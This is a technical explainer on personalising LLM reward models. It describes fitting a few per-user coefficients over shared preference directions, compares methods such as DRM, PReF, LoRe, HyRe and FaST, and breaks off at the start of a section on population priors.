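# Personalising a reward model by fitting a few coefficients over learned preference directions

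## Reward models, comparisons and the idea of a user's coefficients

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, meant to track how much people prefer that answer. Developers of large language models use it in place of a human judge. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they adjust the language model until its answers score highly. A less compute-intensive method is to leave the language model unchanged, generate several answers and keep the one that scores best. The scores are normally the same for everybody, so a person who likes terse answers and a person who likes long, chatty ones get the same ranking.

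A group of methods from early 2025 personalises a reward model by fitting only a handful of numbers for each new user. These methods first use many people's choices to learn a few different scoring directions, which then stay fixed. The numbers fitted for a user determine how much each direction counts for that person.

### From comparisons to scores

The training data rarely contain scores. They consist of comparisons: one person sees a prompt with two answers and picks the better one. To get from choices to scores, developers need a rule that links the two, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), still dominates current practice. Write r(x, y) for the score of answer y to prompt x, y⁺ for the answer the person chose and y⁻ for the one they rejected. Then

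P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻) = σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t)).

If the two answers score 3 and 2, the gap is 1 and the formula gives a 73% chance that a person picks the first. A gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 0 gives 50%. The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so scores of 103 and 102 would also give 73%, and a single score can't be interpreted on its own.

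The developer trains the network by choosing the parameters that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. This means minimising −log σ(gap), summed over all comparisons, with no term for who made each choice. A comparison adds 0.31 to the sum if the model scores the chosen answer 1 point higher than the other answer, and 1.31 if it scores it 1 point lower.

### A preference as a direction

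Developers usually build a reward model out of a pretrained language model. They keep the body of the network and attach a small "reward head", which, as *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) notes, is typically a single linear layer. The body turns the prompt and answer into a list of d numbers, the embedding e(x, y). In the standard design that *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) sets out, this is the network's internal vector at the last position of the text. The head then multiplies each of the d numbers by its own weight and adds up the results. That operation is an inner product:

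r(x, y) = w · e(x, y).

The Bradley-Terry formula depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores. That difference equals w · z, where the embedding difference z = e(x, y⁺) − e(x, y⁻) is the chosen answer's embedding minus the rejected one's.

*Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) treats the weight vector w as a direction in a space of d dimensions (2,048 for the small open model Gemma-2B, 4,096 for Llama-3.1-8B). The model gets a comparison right when the inner product of w and z is positive, and wrong when it is negative. Doubling the length of w makes every prediction more confident but doesn't change which answer wins, so the direction of w is enough to represent a taste in answers. Such a vector is called a reward direction, and an answer's score on it is the inner product of the vector with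 the answer's embedding.

If a person cares about a quality that the embedding does not encode, no choice of w will recover it.

### Where one shared direction fails

Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, give a very simple case of the trouble. A subjective question has two candidate answers, and 51% of the audience prefer the first while 49% prefer the second. A system that cannot tell users apart has two options. It can always give the first answer, and then 49% of people get the answer they like less every single time. Or it can pick at random in proportion to the vote, and then everyone gets the wrong answer about half the time. (The second option is slightly worse on average: it pleases people 50.02% of the time, against 51%.)

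A single reward model trained on these people's comparisons has the same problem. The score gap that best fits a 51 to 49 vote is log(51/49), about 0.04, which is practically a tie. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) describes the same outcome when one user likes formal answers and another likes casual ones. The shared model scores the two styles nearly equally and satisfies neither person. Collecting more comparisons of the same kind only makes the estimate of the gap more precise.

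Barreto and colleagues also describe this as a game. A player chooses one of the two answers and wins if a randomly drawn user prefers it. Let q be the probability that a particular user prefers the first answer. If the player chooses before seeing the user, the best possible chance of winning is max(average q, 1 − average q). If the player sees the user first, it is the average of max(q, 1 − q), which is never lower. In the example, if 51% of people have q = 1 and the rest have q = 0, seeing the user first raises the best chance of winning from 51% to 100%.

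A 51 to 49 vote can also arise when everyone is alike and nearly indifferent, so that each person picks the first answer with probability 0.51. The pooled comparisons look the same, but seeing the user first doesn't help the player, who wins 51% of the time either way. A split vote is therefore weak evidence that personalisation will help. The gain comes from between-user variance, meaning how much people's tastes differ, and measuring it requires several judgements from the same person.

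### The proposal: a shared basis and a few coefficients

The obvious remedy is to learn a separate w for each user, but this requires too much data. A comparison carries at most one bit of information, so ten comparisons cannot determine the 4,096 numbers in w. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) reports that a separate model usually requires thousands of data points per user.

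The way out is to assume that people differ from each other in only a few respects. The developer learns K reward directions v₁, …, v_K from many people's comparisons. This fixed set, shared by all users, is the basis. Each answer then has K basis scores, and each user has K numbers, the coefficients c₁, …, c_K, which combine those scores into one personal reward:

user's reward(x, y) = c₁ (v₁ · e(x, y)) + … + c_K (v_K · e(x, y)).

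This is the same as giving the user a single direction, w = c₁v₁ + … + c_K v_K, which must lie in the K-dimensional subspace spanned by the basis. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026), for instance, used between 1 and 20 directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions. With K = 8, a new user has 8 unknown numbers instead of 4,096. Some versions replace the K linear scores with K learned functions of the prompt and answer but keep the weighted sum.

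Suppose, as a made-up example, that K = 2, with one direction tracking formality and the other brevity (learned directions need not have such tidy labels). Answer A scores 1 point higher than answer B on formality and 1 point lower on brevity. For a user with coefficients of 1.5 for formality and 0.5 for brevity, the reward gap is 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 in favour of A, which gives a 73% chance of choosing A. For a user with the coefficients swapped, the gap is −1 and the chance is 27%. Averaging the two users' coefficients gives a gap of 0 and a 50% chance, which matches neither user, as with the shared reward model.

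The coefficients can only produce combinations of the learned directions. If a user's preferences fall outside those combinations, the fitted reward can't fully match them, however many comparisons the user provides. The assumption may be worth making with a handful of comparisons, but may well not be with thousands.

Eldagla and colleagues write each user's coefficients as a shared part plus a personal deviation. Setting every deviation to zero gives everyone the population direction, which is the single direction that best fits all the comparisons pooled together. A personalised reward should beat this direction as well as the off-the-shelf reward model it started from, because the population direction may already improve on that model without being tailored to the individual. The usual measure is held-out accuracy, the share of a user's comparisons not used for fitting in which the model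 scores the chosen answer higher, where chance is 50%.

### Three jobs, and what "without further training" means

Getting from comparisons to a better answer takes three separate steps, and a method can do well at one and badly at another.

- **Learning the basis.** This happens once, in advance, with plenty of computing power. The comparisons come from the training raters, whose number is m.
- **Setting a new user's coefficients.** A new user is someone who gave no data when the basis was learned. They supply n comparisons, the adaptation set, and everything the system knows about them comes from there.
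- **Using the reward.** The system has to turn the personal reward into answers. It can score a batch of candidate answers and return the best, as Barreto and colleagues do, or it can steer the language model while it writes.

Earlier work had already developed ways to steer a language model between several objectives, such as detail and conciseness. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) points out that some of these methods need only one language model per basis reward and can then produce answers for any mixture of weights. However, the earlier methods took the reward functions as known and required someone to supply the weights, which is difficult because few people could say how much they value conciseness as a number. The weights can instead be estimated from a few comparisons.

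The last job is the hardest to test. With a recorded dataset, a researcher can hide some of a person's comparisons and check whether the model predicts them. But as Bose and colleagues note, the researcher cannot ask that person about a newly generated answer, because the person is no longer available. High accuracy on the hidden comparisons is direct evidence that the coefficients predict choices, but only indirect evidence that people receive better answers.

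Luo and colleagues advertise adaptation to new users "without additional training". This is true in the sense that matters for compute, because no weights change in the network's body or basis directions. But their method still uses the new user's data to measure how well each direction already predicts the user's choices, and gives more weight to the better ones. This step uses a direct formula with no gradient steps. It comes from *Test-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting* (2024), which applies it to a set of reward heads trained on pooled data.

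Shenfeld, Barreto, Bose and their colleagues instead fit the coefficients by logistic regression, a standard statistical method for yes-or-no outcomes. With the basis frozen, this is a convex problem, so the search can't get stuck at a solution that is only locally best. The network runs once over each answer in the adaptation set to produce its basis scores, and the regression then uses only K numbers per comparison. The phrase is misleading if a regression with eight unknowns counts as training, but the regression takes far less computation than retraining a network with billions of weights.

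### Where the idea came from

Film recommender systems faced the same shortage of data long before chatbots did, because each viewer has rated only a few of the thousands of titles. Collaborative filtering predicts a viewer's missing ratings from other viewers' ratings. One form of it, matrix factorisation, became widely known through the Netflix Prize, a public contest to predict film ratings. It gives every film a short list of numbers and every viewer a list of the same length, and predicts a rating from their inner product, so the viewer's numbers act as coefficients on the film's numbers. Koren, Bell and Volinsky (2009), in *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems*, explain each of the viewer's numbers as how much that viewer likes films with the corresponding trait. Some traits were recognisable, such as quirkiness or depth of character development, and others could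 not be interpreted.

Collaborative ranking extended this from ratings to pairwise choices. *Individualized Rank Aggregation using Nuclear Norm Regularization* (2014) argues that methods which merge everyone's choices into one ranking cannot represent differences between users. In *Preference Completion*, Park, Zhang and colleagues (2015) assume that all users judge items by the same small set of features, and they combine that assumption with the Bradley-Terry formula. They credit Rendle and colleagues and Liu and colleagues with doing so first. Their large-scale algorithm alternates between updating the items' features and updating the users' vectors. While the item features are fixed, each user's vector can be fitted separately as a small problem. Adapting a reward model to a new user amounts to running the user-vector update for that person alone.

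Bose and colleagues, who trace this ancestry, also explain what had to change for language models. A film catalogue is finite, so a system can store a list of numbers for each film. For a language model, an item is a prompt together with an answer. The number of possible items is the vocabulary size, 32,000 tokens or more, raised to the power of the text's maximum length, at least 2,048 tokens. No table could hold them all, and almost every answer is new, so the features have to come from the text itself. A reward model's embedding supplies them.

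Several groups proposed this combination within about three months of each other in 2025. Barreto and colleagues say that two of the other papers, PReF and LoRe, concurrently proposed essentially the same architecture as theirs.

- **Decomposed Reward Models** (February), from Luo and colleagues, takes its directions from a statistical analysis of pooled embedding differences, with no record of who made which choice.
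- **PReF** (March), from Shenfeld and colleagues, factorises a table of users' choices and selects which questions to put to a new user.
- **Reward-feature models** (March), from Barreto and colleagues at Google DeepMind, come with a theory of how the error depends on the number of raters as well as the number of comparisons.
- **LoRe** (April), from Bose and colleagues at Meta and the University of Washington, restricts each user's coefficients to non-negative numbers that add up to one.

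## How the shared reward directions are learned

The four main ways to build the basis of shared reward directions differ in how much information they require about the training raters. Decomposed Reward Models (DRM) use pooled comparisons and ignore who made them. PReF, reward-feature models and LoRe need each comparison to be labelled with its rater. HyRe trains many scoring heads on pooled comparisons and uses random numbers to make them differ. FaST needs no comparisons at this stage, because a language model proposes the directions in words.

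### Principal components of pooled comparisons

Luo and colleagues begin with about 550,000 comparisons from a public collection, in which people made some of the choices and GPT models made others. They run every answer through a frozen network and compute the embedding difference z for each comparison. Each z is a point in a space of a few thousand dimensions.

They then apply principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of points spreads out most. The first principal component is the direction of greatest spread. Each later component is the direction of greatest spread at right angles to all the earlier ones, and there are as many components as dimensions. The components are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix Σ, which are the vectors w satisfying Σw = λw, where the number λ is the variance of the points along w.

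Luo and colleagues keep the 50 components with the most variance. PCA doesn't determine which end of an axis is the good one, so they keep both w and −w for each one, which makes K = 100. DRM's rule for setting coefficients produces only positive numbers, so only −w can represent the taste of a user who dislikes what w rewards.

The procedure involves no gradient training and no rater identities, so any ordinary preference dataset will do.

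### Does preference learning lead to principal components?

It isn't obvious why directions of large spread should be directions of preference. Luo and colleagues give a short derivation connecting the two, but it fails for the actual value of a constant that they left as a symbol.

They take the usual training objective and add a penalty on the length of w:

J(w) = E[ log σ(w · z) ] − λ‖w‖², with λ > 0,

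where E is the average over comparisons. At the best w the gradient is zero, which gives

E[ (1 − σ(w · z)) z ] = 2λw.

For small values of t they replace 1 − σ(t) with a straight line, 1/2 + ct, where c is "a constant". They also assume that the embedding differences average to zero, which subtracting the mean guarantees. The 1/2 then drops out and leaves

cΣw = 2λw, or equivalently Σw = (2λ/c) w.

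This has the form of the equation for a principal component, in which the multiplier of w is a variance. The slope of 1 − σ(t) at t = 0 is −1/4, so c = −1/4 and the equation becomes Σw = −8λw. A variance can't be negative, so the only solution is w = 0.

The same problem occurs without the straight-line approximation. The gradient of the exact objective at w = 0 is half the mean of z, which is zero when the differences are centred. Since the objective is strictly concave, w = 0 is its only maximum, so there is no reward direction to learn. Centring causes this by removing the mean of z, which is how the chosen answers differ from the rejected ones on average.

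If the mean, μ, stays in, the same approximation gives

w = 2(Σ + 8λI)⁻¹ μ,

where I is the identity matrix and Σ is now the average of zzᵀ without centring. This is not a principal component in general, although it can be one in special cases, such as when μ happens to lie along a component.

Luo and colleagues first state the problem with the length of w fixed at 1 instead of penalised. The principal components are then stationary points of the approximate objective. However, for centred data this objective is roughly −log 2 − (w · Σw)/8, which is highest when w is the component with the least variance, whereas DRM keeps the components with the most.

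All this is a calculation from the paper's own equations, and Luo and colleagues call the relationship "approximate rather than exact". The calculation doesn't affect their empirical results, because PCA returns the same directions whatever the reason for running it, but it removes a theoretical reason to expect those directions to be preferences.

The recorded choices have very little influence on the directions. Swapping the chosen and rejected answers turns z into −z, which leaves the product zzᵀ unchanged, so the choices affect the covariance matrix only through the mean that PCA subtracts. If that mean is small compared with the spread, randomising all 550,000 choices would give nearly the same 50 directions. DRM's basis mostly describes how pairs of answers differ, and people's preferences affect the reward later, through the coefficients.

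Suppose an embedding has two coordinates, length and politeness. The chosen answer is sometimes much longer than the rejected one and sometimes much shorter (mean difference 0, standard deviation 10), but it is usually a bit more polite (mean difference 1, standard deviation 0.5). PCA makes length the first component, whereas the formula above puts all the weight on politeness and none on length.

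Length might still be the right direction to find for a personalised basis. If half the raters like long answers and half like short ones, the average preference for length is zero, but a new user's coefficient for length matters. The length differences would look the same, though, if nobody cared about length. Pooled comparisons of this kind can't distinguish the two cases, and PCA would put length first in both.

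The method plausibly works as well as it does because the embeddings mostly come from networks that developers had already trained as reward models, so the large differences between answers tend to be ones that some raters cared about. Two of Luo and colleagues' findings fit this explanation. The first component alone predicts benchmark choices about as well as a reward head trained on the same data, and the method does better with a reward model's embeddings than with an ordinary language model's.

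### Learning the directions and the raters' coefficients together

With a rater label on every comparison, developers can search directly for directions that account for people's choices. Write φ(x, y) for the list of K basis scores of an answer, and c_u for the K coefficients of rater u. Training looks for the φ and the coefficients that minimise

−Σ log σ( c_u · [φ(x, y⁺) − φ(x, y⁻)] ),

summed over all the comparisons from all m raters. This is the ordinary reward-model loss with one change, which is that each rater's comparisons use that rater's own coefficients. After training, the developer keeps φ as the basis and can discard the training raters' coefficients.

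This loss can distinguish the two cases in the length example. If half the raters like long answers, a length direction lowers the loss because the two halves can have coefficients of opposite sign. If nobody cares about length, that direction doesn't help predict anyone's choices, however much the answers vary in length.

φ and the coefficients are hard to learn together because the loss multiplies them. Fitting either one is manageable if the other is fixed, at least when φ is linear, but the joint problem isn't convex and has many local minima. If all the scores and coefficients start at zero, the gradient is also zero and training makes no progress.

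Shenfeld and colleagues deal with this in PReF by computing a sensible starting point:

1. They make a table with a row for each rater and a column for each pair of answers. The entry is 1 if the rater preferred the first answer and 0 if they preferred the second.
2. They apply singular value decomposition (SVD), which writes the table as a sum of simple patterns. Each pattern is one number per rater multiplied by one number per pair, and the patterns come in order of how much of the table they account for. Keeping the K largest gives every rater and every pair a list of K numbers.
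3. They train a network to reproduce the pairs' numbers from the text. The table has no column for an answer that nobody has judged, so only a network can score new answers.
4. They refine the network and the raters' coefficients together on the loss above, with a penalty on the squared length of the coefficients.

The last step is necessary because the 0s and 1s are only noisy stand-ins for the probabilities in the Bradley-Terry formula. Shenfeld and colleagues trained ten models with different random seeds and found that results varied much more without the SVD start, particularly for new users. Removing the penalty also made the results less stable.

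Building the table requires several raters to judge the same pairs, which doesn't happen in most datasets. The recorded choices in PRISM, a dataset of feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries, have no such overlap. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore used GPT-4o to simulate the participants from their profiles, with 50 simulated judges for each pair. This produced about 110,000 judgements and filled about 3% of the table. The PReF basis for PRISM thus reflects GPT-4o's predictions of how people with those profiles would disagree, and these may be inaccurate.

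Reward-feature models and LoRe minimise the loss directly without building the table, so they need only the rater labels. They differ in how much of the network they train. Barreto and colleagues take Gemma 1.1 2B, a small open language model, replace its final layer with K outputs, and train it by gradient descent from its pretrained weights. Because training can change what the network encodes, the basis isn't limited to what the original embedding contained.

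In their experiments, Bose and colleagues freeze the embedding and learn a matrix with K rows of 4,096 numbers, which turns the embedding into K scores. With K = 10 and 643 training raters from PRISM, LoRe learns 40,960 numbers for the matrix and 6,430 coefficients for the raters. They also describe versions that put a small nonlinear network on top of the embedding or adjust the earlier layers. LoRe averages the loss within each rater before summing across raters, so someone with 10 comparisons counts as much as someone with 1,000.

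LoRe's coefficients can't be negative, so it needs two directions, v and −v, to represent a quality that some raters like and others dislike. DRM also uses two directions for such a quality. Eldagla and colleagues explain that v alone covers the same tastes if its coefficient can have either sign.

A joint fit will also learn from any other difference between chosen and rejected answers. Eldagla and colleagues found that the code released with LoRe stored each chosen answer as plain text and each rejected answer as a list, so the rejected answers reached the network wrapped in brackets and quotation marks. All K directions converged on a single direction that detected this punctuation. Once both kinds of answer had the same format, the directions no longer collapsed into one.

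### Many heads with random parts

HyRe, the source of DRM's weighting formula, uses a different kind of basis. It attaches 100 heads to one pretrained reward model and trains them all on the same pooled comparisons, without rater identities (Lee, Williams and colleagues, 2024, *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting*; an earlier version had "Test-Time" in the title).

Heads trained on the same data would tend to end up the same. To prevent this, HyRe scores each answer with the sum of two parts in each head, one that training adjusts and one that stays fixed at random values (a "prior network"). Both parts are small networks with one hidden layer of 128 units, so HyRe learns K functions instead of K directions. Training minimises the total loss of all the heads, and each adjustable part has to compensate for a different random part. The heads should come to agree where the comparisons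 clearly favour one answer, but their random parts still make them differ where the comparisons don't settle which is better. The 100 heads add about 550,000 parameters, or 0.03%, to a model with 2 billion.

The hope is that the comparisons leave the reward undetermined in the places where raters disagreed. Lee and colleagues illustrate this with a toy problem in which each simulated labeller divides a square with a different straight line. When they trained on everyone's labels together, the average of the heads followed the consensus, while individual heads had their own, sharper boundaries. Making the random parts larger improved the agreement between a labeller left out of training and the best-matching head.

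Nothing in the training links a head to a kind of person, so a head that suits someone with unusual tastes has to arise by chance. Having 100 heads makes this more likely. The loss also has no term that rewards the heads for differing, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they may become copies of one another, in which case reweighting them does nothing.

The evidence on how often the heads collapse is mixed. On 21 parts of a reward-model benchmark, Lee and colleagues found that a single head disagreed with the whole ensemble about 19% of the time on average. Luo and colleagues trained a similar ensemble as a baseline for DRM and got the same accuracy, to three decimal places, with 20 different adaptation sets, as one would expect if the heads had nearly collapsed. The difference might come from the size of the random parts, which Lee and colleagues multiply by 100 in their preference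 experiments.

### Features with names

In *FaST*, Thonet, Kruszewski and colleagues (2025) reverse the usual order by deciding what the features mean before measuring anything. Every user in their setting fills in a fixed questionnaire of around 100 questions, each with a few possible answers.

In FaST, Thonet and colleagues put the whole questionnaire into one prompt and ask GPT-4o for a list of features that describe how the answers differ. The prompt includes the questions and all the answers, but not which answers people chose. For each feature, GPT-4o writes a question, such as how much humour an explanation contains, and describes the lowest and highest scores. A smaller language model with 3 or 4 billion parameters then rates each answer from 1 to 5 on each feature. The score is the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the small model gives each one. For example,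 a probability of 0.4 for a 3 and 0.6 for a 4 gives a score of 3.6. As in the other methods, the user's reward is a weighted sum of these scores. Thonet and colleagues use 20 features.

This method needs no training raters (m = 0), so a developer with no preference data can use it. However, the features describe how the questionnaire's answers vary, so GPT-4o is unlikely to propose humour as a feature if none of the answers contains a joke. Scoring is also slower than with LoRe, because each answer needs 20 passes through a language model, one per feature, instead of one pass and a small matrix multiplication.

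The names make a user's coefficients easier to read, but the small model may not measure what a name describes. If two features usually rise and fall together, such as informality and humour, a few comparisons can't show which one the user cares about.

### What a learned direction can mean

Barreto and colleagues suggest that each learned feature can be interpreted as a criterion people use, and a rater's coefficient as how much they value it. Shenfeld and colleagues point out a problem with this interpretation when the basis is learned jointly, as do Eldagla and colleagues.

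Put the K directions side by side as the columns of a matrix V, so that a user with coefficients c has the reward direction Vc. Now take any invertible K × K matrix R. Replace the directions with VR and every user's coefficients with R⁻¹c. The result is

(VR)(R⁻¹c) = Vc,

so every user gives every answer the same reward as before. No number of comparisons can favour one version over the other. In statistical terms, the individual directions are not identified.

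In the earlier example, one user has coefficients of 1.5 for formality and 0.5 for brevity, and another has the two swapped. The two directions can be replaced with their sum and their difference, which might be called "formal and brief" and "formal rather than brief". The first user's coefficients are then 1 and 0.5, and the second user's are 1 and −0.5. Two people who weighed both criteria differently in the old basis now agree completely on one criterion and have opposite views on the other. Both descriptions fit the data equally well, and a training run could produce either.

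Each method narrows the choice of basis but doesn't determine it. PReF penalises the squared length of the coefficients, but rotating the basis doesn't change that length, so all rotations remain possible. LoRe requires each rater's direction to be a weighted average of the K basis directions, which rules out most other bases. The basis directions are then the corners of a shape that encloses all the raters. If the raters aren't right at the corners, the corners can move outwards and the coefficients can adjust to give the same rewards.

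This undermines any claim that "direction 3 is humour" based only on its alignment with a humour vector. Alignment is usually measured by the cosine, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposites. The choice of R can make direction 3 align with the humour vector as closely as the basis allows, or not at all, without changing any prediction.

R does not change the K-dimensional subspace that the directions span, each user's combined direction Vc, or the population direction. So it is meaningful to claim that some combination of the basis predicts people's choices about humour, or that a certain user's reward favours funny answers. Eldagla and colleagues report only quantities that R does not change. Where they need separate axes, they propose finding the principal axes of the users' deviations from the population direction and rotating them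 with varimax, a standard method that makes each axis depend heavily on a few items and little on the rest.

DRM avoids this problem because principal components are unique, apart from their sign, as long as no two have the same variance. But this uniqueness comes from PCA requiring the components to be at right angles and ordered by variance, and there's no reason for human tastes to fit either rule. Doubling the scale of one coordinate of the embedding would also change the components.

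Luo and colleagues nevertheless report that their directions capture qualities such as humour and safety. They scored 100 directions on each benchmark category and noted the best one. With one of their two reward models, component 9 picked the preferred answer in 96% of the humour comparisons, against 69% for an ordinary trained head. Choosing the best of 100 directions on the same items inflates its accuracy, but not nearly enough to explain the 96%. With just over 80 items, the best of 100 random guessers would get about 64%.

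The direction does separate the humorous answers from the others in that test. It's less clear that it represents humour specifically, because component 9 also tied for best on user-friendliness, and component 12 came top on both storytelling and linguistic creativity. The case for a safety direction is weaker. With the smaller reward model, the best direction for safety did slightly worse than the ordinary head. With the larger one, it was the first component, which was also the best overall. Luo and colleagues say they didn't examine the directions by hand.

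Shenfeld and colleagues had a better test because they had built simulated users with known tastes, such as formal or informal and verbose or concise. They took the principal components of the learned features, showed GPT-4 the answers at each extreme, and asked what distinguished them. GPT-4 gave labels such as "Informal vs. Formal" and "Conciseness vs. Elaborateness", which were close to some of the tastes they had built in. That match is the evidence, since GPT-4 would presumably offer a label for any axis. Recorded human choices don't come with a list of known tastes, so the labels can't be checked in the same way.

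### Concept vectors depend on who wrote the examples

Another way to interpret a direction is to compare it with a vector for a named concept. Eldagla and colleagues make these vectors by having a language model write pairs of answers that differ in one quality, such as confidence. The confidence vector is the average embedding of the high-confidence answers minus the average for the low-confidence ones. This comparison avoids the identification problem because it works on quantities that don't depend on R, such as the population direction, but it has a different problem.

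Eldagla and colleagues built vectors for six concepts twice, using the same prompts and changing only the model that wrote the answers. If the vectors captured the concepts themselves, the two versions of each vector should be nearly the same.

| Concept | Cosine between the two models' vectors |
|---|---|
| Creativity | 0.95 |
| Formatting | 0.93 |
| Diversity | 0.83 |
| Fluency | 0.78 |
| Confidence | 0.76 |
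| Repetition | −0.25 |

The cosine between the vectors built from the two models' pairs averages 0.67. Noise in the estimates can't account for the difference between the two models' vectors, because vectors built from separate halves of one model's pairs had cosines of 0.85 to 0.99. For repetition, the two models' vectors point in somewhat opposite directions, although both sets of text looked correct on inspection. A reward direction could therefore seem to favour repetition according to one model's examples and penalise it according to the other's.

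The alignments that researchers try to interpret are much smaller than these discrepancies. The population direction's cosines with the concept vectors were around 0.03 to 0.08. These values can be statistically significant, because random directions in 4,096 dimensions rarely have a cosine beyond about 0.03 with a given vector. But a cosine of 0.08 accounts for less than 1% of a direction's squared length. When Eldagla and colleagues repeated the comparison with the second model's vectors, the concepts stayed in the same order, but diversity was no longer distinguishable from chance. They recommend either reporting which model wrote the examples or averaging over several models.

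Different names can also refer to nearly the same vector. In the library of eleven concepts, the vectors for safety and values had a cosine of 0.98, and the whole library varied about as much as three or four independent directions would. Evidence that a reward direction is about safety would therefore be almost equally good evidence that it is about values.

### How many directions to keep

A larger K lets the basis represent more tastes, but it also means estimating more coefficients for each new user from the same few comparisons. Published values of K vary widely.

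| Method | Source | K | How they chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRM | Luo and colleagues | 100 (50 components, both signs) | Gains levelled off beyond 100 |
| PReF | Shenfeld and colleagues | 8 for simulated traits, 6 for PRISM | Gains flattened after about 6 on PRISM |
| Reward-feature models | Barreto and colleagues | Often 32, up to 128 | Tried several values |
| LoRe | Bose and colleagues | Between 2 and 50 | Accuracy on validation data |
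| HyRe | Lee and colleagues | 100 | Most of the gain came by 25, little after 50 |
| FaST | Thonet and colleagues | 20 | Length of GPT-4o's feature list |

Shenfeld and colleagues offer the nearest thing to a rule for choosing K, the number of reward functions. They gave each new PRISM user a fixed budget of 40 comparisons and increased K. Predictions improved up to about six functions and very little after that. The singular values of the training table, which measure how much of the table each successive pattern accounts for, fell steeply and then levelled out, with the bend (the "elbow") also at about six. A developer could therefore look for the elbow before training anything, instead of training with many values of K. The evidence comes from one dataset with simulated judgements, so the figure of six probably reflects GPT-4o's role-play more than it reflects people. Looking for an elbow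 might well work on human data too, provided that enough raters judge the same pairs.

K, the number of learned features, need not equal the number of criteria people use. Barreto and colleagues gave their simulated raters 13 criteria, but the model handled varied tastes best with 32 or more features. Extra features may help because the network learns only rough versions of the true ones.

The number of training raters, m, also limits how large K should be. If K is as large as m, the basis can give each rater a separate direction and need not find what they have in common. Barreto and colleagues warn that an oversized model may become a set of independent reward models, one per rater, which would be of little use for new raters. One of LoRe's datasets has only 20 training raters, but its search over K extends to 50, so values of 20 or more would allow this. Choosing K by accuracy on validation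 data offers some protection, and more if those data come from people outside the training set.

DRM and HyRe can use 100 directions or heads because their formula scores each one separately and then takes a weighted average, instead of fitting 100 free numbers to each user. They probably also need more, since neither method selects for differences between people, and a large collection is more likely to include something that suits a given user. But Luo and colleagues found that with only three comparisons the results were unstable and a smaller set of directions could do better, because so few comparisons can't show which of 100 directions should get the most weight.

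## How a few comparisons set the coefficients

With the basis fixed, each comparison from a new user reduces to K numbers, called its projections, p. The k-th projection is v_k · z, the chosen answer's score on direction k minus the rejected answer's. Coefficients c predict a reward gap of c · p, and the prediction is right if the gap is positive.

With a handful of comparisons, many values of c usually fit equally well. The methods differ in how they choose among these values, and each way of choosing amounts to an assumption about what people are like.

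One example will do for nearly all of them. Take the two directions for formality and brevity again, and a new user who has made five comparisons with these projections:

(1, −0.5), (0.5, −1), (1, 0.5), (−0.5, −1), (0.5, −0.5).

In the first comparison, the chosen answer scored 1 point higher on formality and half a point lower on brevity. The user picked the more formal answer four times out of five, and the longer answer just as often, so they seem to like formal, long answers.

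### Why plain logistic regression can fail

Barreto and colleagues use ordinary logistic regression. They look for the c that minimises

−Σ log σ(c · pᵢ),

where the sum runs over the user's n comparisons. There is no penalty and no restriction on c.

In the example, c = (1, −1) gives gaps of 1.5, 1.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 1, so it gets all five comparisons right, with a loss of 1.66. But (10, −10) also gets them all right, with gaps ten times as large, and its loss is only 0.013. Scaling the coefficients up further always lowers the loss, so there is no best c, even though the problem is convex.

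With small adaptation sets, the regression will often have no finite solution. If n is no larger than K, and no comparison's projections are a linear combination of the others', some c gives every comparison a gap of exactly 1. Scaling up that c keeps reducing the loss, so no finite c minimises it. Barreto and colleagues tested a model with 32 features on users who supplied 10 or 30 comparisons, so their regression generally had no finite solution and their coefficients depended on when the optimiser stopped.

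That can still work well. If the search starts at c = 0, the first gradient step moves c in the direction of Σpᵢ/2, which is (1.25, −1.25) here and looks sensible. Stopping early keeps the coefficients moderate, but the result then depends heavily on the step size and the number of steps, neither of which appears in the formula.

The other rules give finite coefficients for the example. They include Meta Reward Modeling (MRM), which Cai, Li and colleagues introduced in *One Adapts to Any* (2026). The last column of the table gives the predicted probability of the user's fourth choice, which was the less formal answer.

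| Rule | Coefficients (formality, brevity) | Probability of the fourth choice |
|---|---|---|
| Penalised logistic regression, β = 1 (PReF) | (0.74, −0.74) | 59% |
| The same with β = 10 | (0.12, −0.12) | 51% |
| Penalised deviation from a population at (1, 0) (RBD) | (1.39, −0.75) | 51% |
| Non-negative weights that sum to one (LoRe) | (1, 0) | 38% |
| Reweighting by summed loss (HyRe's formula) | (0.42, −0.42) | 55% |
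| Reweighting by averaged loss (DRM) | (0.12, −0.12) | 52% |
| One gradient step from (1, 0) (MRM) | (1.30, −0.59) | 49% |

### A penalty on large coefficients

Shenfeld and colleagues penalise the squared length of c (a ridge penalty), as they do in training. PReF minimises

−Σ log σ(c · pᵢ) + (β/2)‖c‖².

The penalty keeps growing as c gets longer, whereas the loss can't fall below zero, so there is always exactly one best c. With β = 0.1, the best c in the example is (2.23, −2.23), and larger values of β shrink it towards zero. All these solutions get the five comparisons right. They differ only in confidence because the two directions happen to be symmetric in this example. In general, the penalty also changes the balance between directions.

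The penalty can be read as an assumption that users' coefficients follow a normal distribution with mean zero and variance 1/β in each direction. Under that assumption, the c that minimises PReF's formula is the most probable one given the user's choices. So β should be smaller when people's coefficients vary more. The developer has to estimate that variance from the training raters, because five comparisons from one person can't be used to measure how much people differ.

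When the penalty β is large, the logistic regression solution is approximately Σpᵢ/(2β). This has the same direction as the first gradient step in the unpenalised problem. The crude method of subtracting the rejected answers' average scores from the chosen answers' average scores also gives this direction.

Zero is an odd default, though. PReF gives every answer a reward of zero for a user who has supplied no comparisons, even if nearly all the training raters agreed about some answers. It then has to relearn the tastes people share from each new user.

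### Starting from the population

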